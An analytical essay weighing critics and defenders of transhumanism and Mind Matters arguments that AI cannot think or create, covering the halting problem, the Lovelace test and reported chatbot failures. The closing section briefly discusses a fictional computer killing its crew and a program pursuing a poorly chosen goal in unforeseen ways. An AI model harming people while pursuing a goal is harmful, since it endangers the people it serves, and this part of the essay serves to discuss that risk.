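Smith expects that a movement promising an end to death will justify almost anything to achieve it. His best evidence is an article in which Istvan defended extreme acts, "even starting wars", if they would speed up life extension. In his 2024 reply, Smith said he knew and liked Istvan but condemned this view, and noted that the two published responses had only debated whether Istvan was too pessimistic. Smith was right to condemn it, but other transhumanists don't necessarily share it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, rejects coercion. His paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argues for "strongly defending human rights and individual choice".

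Smith (2011) based the charge of eugenics on a proposal by the transhumanist Kyle Munkittrick for "parental licensing", under which people would need permission to have children. Such licensing would be coercive, although Munkittrick also wanted the law to protect adults' control over their own bodies as strongly as it protects free speech.

Smith's reading of the *Transhumanist Bill of Rights* is less convincing. In The American Spectator's *The Transhumanist Bill of Wrongs* (2018), he called the document authoritarian because it would make society pay for universal health care, a basic income and life extension. Taxes for these would be compulsory, as taxes for roads already are. He also objected to an article that would stop hostile religious or cultural groups from using the law against life extension. But that article protects "peaceful, voluntary measures", and any constitutional right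 limits what a majority can do.

Cannon answers the charge of eugenics by pointing to consent, which he says is what most people find lacking in eugenics. Bostrom likewise calls the government eugenics programs of the last century "thoroughly discredited" and wants families to decide for themselves. But Farman notes that Julian Huxley, the biologist who coined the term "transhumanism" in 1957, held eugenicist views.

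Consent works well for adults, but a child cannot agree to the genes that parents choose. In the 2005 review, Smith objected that such children would become what their parents wanted instead of what they wanted to be. Cannon (2006) answered a later version of Smith's argument in *Transhumanists Are Not Oppressive Cave Dwellers*. He wrote that transhumanists want to give children more choices, and admitted that some parents would make harmful mistakes. Bostrom, answering other critics, points out that nobody consents to the genes they get by chance either. He thinks health and a wide range of talents would give a child more freedom, and he would allow laws against harmful changes.

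Bostrom's argument is persuasive for resistance to disease but weaker for traits that mainly satisfy the parents' tastes. An error in heritable editing could also harm descendants who had no part in the decision.

Smith sometimes uses "eugenics" too broadly. In *Transhumanism, the Lazy Way to Human 'Improvement'* (Mind Matters, 2019), he applied it to the claim that people can improve on what evolution, intelligent design or Creation produced. A vaccine makes such an improvement by giving people an immunity they weren't born with. The historical eugenics movement was much worse, because it ranked people by supposed quality and stopped those at the bottom from having children.

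### Would enhancement end equality?

Fear of such a ranking is central to Smith's case. In the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *The Trouble with Transhumanism* (2006), he wrote that the movement rejects "the intrinsic and equal value of all human life". He had heard Hughes attack "human racism" at a Stanford conference. This is Hughes's term for the belief that moral status comes from being human. Hughes would base rights on personhood instead. Smith warned that this would exclude the unborn, infants and people with profound brain injuries, the same objection he makes to Singer.

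Cannon (2006), in *The Trouble With Transhumanism ... Antagonists*, replied to an earlier posting of Smith's article. He said that Hughes was condemning just the belief that only humans could be persons of value. He also said he knew of no transhumanist who wanted to kill brain-injured patients for their organs. But Hughes goes further than Cannon suggests. In *Humanism for personhood* (2004), a general argument that doesn't mention Smith, Hughes says that fetuses and the brain-dead are not persons and that being biologically human is "irrelevant to personhood". Smith therefore described the principle correctly, although Hughes does not list infants among the non-persons there.

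A transhumanist can reject that principle. Bostrom names Smith among his opponents but argues with others, including Francis Fukuyama. Fukuyama feared that enhanced people would cause infants, disabled people or the unenhanced to lose moral status. Bostrom answers that a society can grant moral status to one group without taking it from another. Western societies extended full status to women and non-white people, and he thinks they could do the same for posthumans.

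The writer Peter Clarke challenged Smith's belief in human exceptionalism, arguing that humans differ from other animals only in degree. Smith replied in the 2019 article that no other species makes art, builds civilizations or practices science. That may show that humans are remarkable, but it can't show that they are equal, because individuals differ greatly in these abilities.

Smith's own theory avoids the problem by making equal worth independent of ability. If he is right, a woman with a memory implant and a man with dementia have the same worth, and no enhancement could change that. The theory is less clear about descendants so altered that they might not count as human. If they didn't, they would have no rights under his theory, however intelligent they were, while ordinary humans would keep theirs.

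Enhancement could endanger people's willingness to treat one another as equals. Arina Grossu Agnew, a fellow of Smith's center, raises this danger in the notes to *The Trouble with Transhumanism*, an episode of the Humanize podcast, where she asks whether society is splitting into the "enhanced" and the "natural". Istvan writes that designer babies and other new beings will "indubitably be superior to humans". He means superior in ability, but people have often used greater ability to justify ruling others.

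Bostrom expects laws and institutions to prevent this, as they already protect weak people from strong ones. He also expects a continuous range of abilities, with no sharp line between two species. He notes that the tallest 90 percent of people could gang up on the shortest tenth but don't. This example offers only limited reassurance, because height gives people little control over courts, armies or companies. Greater intelligence might give the enhanced much more control, especially if only rich families could afford enhancement.

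In *Beyond The Human Race*, Hughes also doubts that humanity will divide into two camps and says the real conflict will be over access to the technology. In *Citizen Cyborg*, he proposed that a future world government pay for everyone's enhancement. Smith called this "utterly ludicrous" in a world where millions of children die of malnutrition, measles and malaria.

Universal access to enhancements would reduce the gap between rich and poor, but it could increase the pressure on anyone who preferred to remain unenhanced. A worker whose colleagues all had memory implants might have to get one to keep a job, even if no law required it. Istvan sees such pressure as a reason to go ahead. He writes that if humanity doesn't want to be left behind by its own creations, it "may have no choice but to upgrade itself".

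## Why Marks and Mind Matters say machines cannot think or create

If Robert J. Marks is right about intelligent machines, Istvan's worry about falling behind them is largely groundless. Marks accepts that computers beat people at many tasks, but in *Non-Computable You* (2022) he argues that they will never have some human traits. In a lecture proposal, Marks (2026) repeated that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding". He compared this limit to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge. Mathematicians have proved that impossibility, so the comparison implies that the limit on AI is equally certain.

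### The argument from algorithms

Marks, in *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*, an excerpt from the book's first chapter, defines an algorithm as a step-by-step set of instructions for a task. A cake recipe is an algorithm, and so are the directions to his house. An algorithm can include chance, as Monopoly does with dice. His argument has four steps:

1. Every computer program is an algorithm.
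2. Computers therefore cannot do anything non-algorithmic.
3. Some human traits are non-algorithmic.
4. No computer will ever have those traits.

Marks supports the third step with the example of a lemon's taste. You could describe the juice's chemistry and the mechanics of the bite to a man born without taste or smell, and he still wouldn't know what a lemon tastes like. Philosophers call such felt qualities "qualia". Marks reasons that if nobody can write an experience down as instructions, nobody can program it. He says the same of the pain he felt when a doctor set his broken wrist, which a program could describe but never duplicate.

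### The halting problem

Marks takes the word "non-computable" from mathematics. The standard example is the halting problem, which goes back to a 1936 paper by Alan Turing. Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1. The problem is to find a single algorithm that can correctly determine, for any program and input, whether the program will stop.

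Suppose someone had such an algorithm, called H. A programmer could use it to build another program, D. When D receives the code of any program, it uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever".

When D is given its own code, it runs forever if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

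Every program either stops or runs forever, so the question of whether it stops always has a correct answer, but no algorithm can give that answer for every program. A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input, and mathematicians call it non-computable if no algorithm gets every output right.

### From functions to experiences

The taste of a lemon is not a function, because it doesn't assign outputs to inputs. There is no output for an algorithm to get wrong, so a proof like Turing's halting proof cannot apply to it. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition non-computable. He writes that no such argument is as generally accepted as the halting proof.

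Marks could mean "non-algorithmic" more loosely, as anything that instructions alone can't supply. But machines have many such properties. For example, a laptop gets warm when it runs a program, though the instructions alone produce no heat. Marks could answer that heat comes from the hardware and that experience is different. That may be so, but it is a claim about the nature of consciousness, and the theory of computation can't settle it.

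The lemon example would also rule out experience in humans. A complete description of a human brain tasting a lemon wouldn't give the man the taste either, yet people taste lemons. A description can fail to convey an experience even when the thing it describes has one.

Marks may still be right that computers feel nothing. Searle's point that a simulated storm gets nobody wet is some reason to think so, but it doesn't depend on the halting problem.

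### Do people exceed algorithms?

To show that people can do what computers can't, Marks would need a task with checkable answers that people can perform and no algorithm can. The halting problem would qualify if people could solve it, but nobody has a method that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For example, a short program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it found one. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it would never stop.

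In *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016), Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, pointed out that people with extraordinary powers of mental arithmetic can multiply huge numbers or extract square roots, tasks that have fast algorithms. He had never read of anyone who could factor arbitrary 100-digit numbers, a task with no known fast algorithm. This hints that the brain is a computer, but the evidence concerns only speed, since a slow algorithm can factor any number.

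*Effective Computation by Human and Machine* sets out the thesis that a Turing machine (Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer) can compute any function of positive integers that a human can compute by following rules. The thesis does not cover insight, and Marks says his arguments about insight echo those of the physicist Roger Penrose.

Penrose relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so they must be doing more than following those rules. The usual reply is that they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and people are sometimes wrong about that. A machine can also prove that *if* the rules are consistent, the statement is true.

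A claim in Marks's own publication makes his position harder to defend. According to a Mind Matters article on why faster computers won't be smarter, "all physical phenomena can be modeled by a Turing machine". If this is correct, a Turing machine can model everything the brain does, because the brain is physical, and people can exceed algorithms only if part of the mind isn't physical. Marks believes that part of the mind isn't physical, but he has to establish this separately. Otherwise, only his examples support the third step of his argument.

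### The Lovelace test

Creativity is easier to investigate than taste, because other people can examine what a creative machine produces. Marks relies on the Lovelace test, which Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) proposed in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* as a replacement for the Turing test. They complained that the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart, encourages programmers to build systems that trick people. The Lovelace test is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions to originate anything".

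A machine passes the Lovelace test if it produces an output and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, which rules out a hardware fluke.

In *Machines with Minds?*, Marks says that no AI has passed. His first case is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that astonished experts. Marks accepts that the programmers probably didn't foresee the move, but says AlphaGo did what they had trained it to do, which was play Go.

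His other case comes from his work for the US Office of Naval Research. In a simulated room, "bullies" hunted a swarm of "dweebs". Marks and his colleague Ben Thompson used an evolutionary program to search thousands of rules for the ones that kept the swarm alive longest. In the winning strategy, one dweeb led all the bullies in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When the bullies killed it, another took its place. Nobody had written self-sacrifice into the code, but Marks still gives the program a fail because it searched for the best strategy as instructed.

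Marks is right that surprise isn't enough, since a designer may be surprised by a result and then work out how it happened. But he changes the test when he says a machine would pass by doing "anything outside of what code was programmed to do". He suggests that AlphaGo would pass if it beat all comers at Parcheesi without extra programming, or engaged in trash talk. The 2001 test depends on whether designers can explain the result, not on whether the machine departs from its program. No computer ever departs from its program, so the first step of his argument guarantees that every machine will fail.

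If Marks only means that a machine must do something its makers didn't specifically prepare it for, chatbots do this all the time. They can also explain the rules of Go, which he faulted AlphaGo for being unable to do. Mind Matters answered a similar point about GPT-3, an early language model, by saying its programmers intended it to learn from patterns of words and generate interesting responses. If the intention is described that broadly, almost any response would count as intended.

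Whether today's language models pass the original test depends on what counts as an explanation. Engineers can trace every calculation, but they often can't say in ordinary terms why a model produced one plot twist rather than another. If tracing the arithmetic is enough, no digital computer can pass. Otherwise, many systems pass, including an image classifier that inexplicably mistakes a dog for a muffin. A model that passes could also fail later because engineers learned more about it, even though its output stayed the same.

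Selmer Bringsjord saw part of this problem. In *Thinking Machines?* (2020), a Mind Matters interview, he told Marks that deep learning meant the test needed updating. He would replace the designer with an "ideal observer" who knows everything about the system. The test would then no longer depend on what engineers don't know, but such an observer could follow every step of any program. Bringsjord added that neuroscientists have no idea how John Updike's brain produced a page of his fiction. But neuroscientists aren't ideal observers, so the comparison holds Updike to an easier standard than programs.

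In the second part of the interview, Bringsjord granted that black-box systems meet one of his criteria, although he said they had learned only mathematically simple tasks. He told Mind Matters that a good novel with no pre-stored passages would get his attention. That standard is more useful because readers could judge the result.

Others have tried to make the test more precise. According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that it sets no clear or measurable parameters. He proposed a "Lovelace 2.0" in which an evaluator sets defined constraints for the creative work. Georgios Mappouras, an AI researcher who discussed the test's limitations on Marks's podcast, doesn't rule out machine creativity and wants a test that could recognize it.

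### Egnor and Shallit on meaning

In 2020, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor argued on Mind Matters that every thought is about something, while computation "always lacks meaning in itself". Shallit replied on March 13 on his blog, *Recursivity*. He noted that the mathematics program Maple gives π²/6 as the sum of the infinite series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., and asked who could deny that this has meaning. He also asked how weather forecasts could be accurate if the computations behind them meant nothing. Egnor had remarked that a word processor doesn't care about the opinions typed into it. Shallit replied that a secretary, who does have a mind, may not care about the boss's letters either.

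In *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn't know how computers work*, Egnor answered that Shallit and the programmer did all the thinking. He argued that a printing press can print *Hamlet* without understanding a word, and that stones spelling SOS on a beach are a message only if a castaway, rather than a storm, arranged them. Likewise, a computer used to forecast the weather doesn't know whether it is raining. People measure the weather, write the programs and interpret the forecasts.

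Shallit and Egnor use "meaning" differently. Shallit shows that a computer's output carries information about numbers or the weather. Egnor denies that the output means anything to the computer, and a forecast could be accurate even if nothing inside the machine understood rain. But Egnor also writes that patterns in nature never have meaning unless a mind causes them, and this principle applies to brains too, because firing neurons are a pattern in nature. He avoids the problem by holding that abstract thought is immaterial. Readers who don't share that belief have no reason to apply his principle to circuits but not to neurons.

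Egnor also claimed that a computer could tell the two senses of "lie" apart only if programmers made it respond to different contexts. Language models now learn to do this from examples, without anyone writing a rule for the word. Marks similarly claimed that AI can't recognize the ambiguity in the headline "Tuna Biting Off Washington Coast". *Why Artificial Intelligence Can Never Outpace Humans*, The Federalist's favorable review of his book, accepts that programs increasingly interpret such ambiguities but says they are only getting better at mimicking understanding. That defense turns a claim about what AI can't do into one that no performance could disprove.

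The opposing view separates understanding from feeling. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that human understanding mostly doesn't depend on consciousness. Where it does, he says, it requires only that many parts of a mind can use the same information at once, which current models can replicate. He doesn't claim that they feel anything. In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, Sripada (2026) adds that cognitive science long had little explanation for how a mechanism could produce open-ended language or flexible reasoning, and that language models are changing this. These models may not work as brains do, but they weaken the argument that no mechanism could have such abilities.

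### Gary Smith's tests

Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College and a senior fellow of the Bradley Center, makes claims that anyone can check. In *AI Is Still a Delusion*, published by Mind Matters in June 2024, he asked three chatbots how many weighings on a balance scale it takes to find the heavier of two coins. The answer is one, but ChatGPT 3.5 and Copilot both added a third coin, and Gemini put both coins on the same side of the scale. Smith concluded that language models don't know what words mean.

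Smith reported that ChatGPT failed when he asked it to start with 47 pennies, throw away 44 and divide the rest into equal groups. Shallit tried the same problem in *Yet Another Crappy Analysis of AI* (2023), and ChatGPT correctly put one penny in each of three groups. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so neither result proves much by itself.

Gary Smith continued to report errors by later models. In 2025, he reported that GPT-5 had labeled a drawing with "SHOULDER" pointing at a hat and "HAND" pointing at a knee. The name "GPT-5" does not make clear which model he was testing. Willison (2025) quotes the AI commentator Ethan Mollick's warning that "GPT-5" sometimes gave users the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) reproduces another of Smith's tests, in which he made three changes to the bishops and knights in chess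 that canceled out. An OpenAI model "thought" for 28 seconds and wrote 1,406 words of advice that did not mention that the game was unchanged.

Smith wrote in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (January 2026) that things had "not improved much". Elementary mistakes continued that summer. *Generative AI Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a July exchange about an argument of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". A paid version of ChatGPT judged the argument sound with qualifications, then unsound, then sound again, without any relevant new information.

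These examples are good evidence that fluent answers can be unreliable, but weaker evidence that models don't know what words mean. Shallit objects that a model can fail a problem and still understand the words in it, and that understanding comes in degrees. Wrong answers can count against a model's understanding only if right answers count in its favor. But a right answer to one of Smith's published puzzles may show only that the puzzle was in the model's training data. Smith has cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

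### A mathematical result from 2026

Mathematics is a harder test for AI than pennies are. In 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions.

This doesn't contradict Marks's definition of computability, because he writes that "all mathematical proofs are algorithmic". In principle, a computer could find any proof that exists by generating every possible string of symbols in order and checking each one, but for a hard problem that would take impossibly long. Mathematicians succeed by recognizing which ideas are promising, which people usually call creativity. The result therefore counts against Marks's claim that AI will never be creative.

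Marks made his January statement before the result. He could respond to it as he did to AlphaGo, by saying that engineers trained the model to do mathematics and it did. But universities also train mathematicians, and people don't generally consider their proofs less creative for that.

The sociologist of science Harry Collins proposes a narrower limit in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in a "closed space" with clean data or fixed rules, including some that people can't make, but argues that science also requires membership of a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems. Collins's limit is easier to test than Marks's, because scientists can see whether an AI introduces a concept that they find useful. Mathematicians also invent concepts to solve old problems, though, so mathematics may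 be less closed than its rules of proof make it look.

### Marks on the dangers of AI

Marks thinks machines will never have minds, so he sees the danger in how people build and use them. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spaceship's computer kills members of the crew. According to Mind Matters, Marks blames faulty programming rather than a computer deciding to take over, and he thinks it would be stupid to hand risky operations to AI. Gary Smith likewise writes that the real danger is that people think computers are smarter than they are and trust them with decisions computers shouldn't make.

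That is sensible advice, but blaming the programmers doesn't make a dangerous system safer. Another, more pessimistic Mind Matters article concluded that nobody can guarantee a benevolent AI. It cited Rice's theorem, a generalization of the halting problem, under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property. The conclusion goes too far, because engineers can still prove properties of particular programs, but the concern applies even if machines aren't conscious.

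The program that ran Marks's swarm felt nothing and followed its code exactly. Marks had asked it to keep the swarm alive as long as possible, and it did so by sacrificing one dweeb after another, which he hadn't foreseen. A program that pursued a badly chosen goal while controlling real equipment could harm people in the same way.
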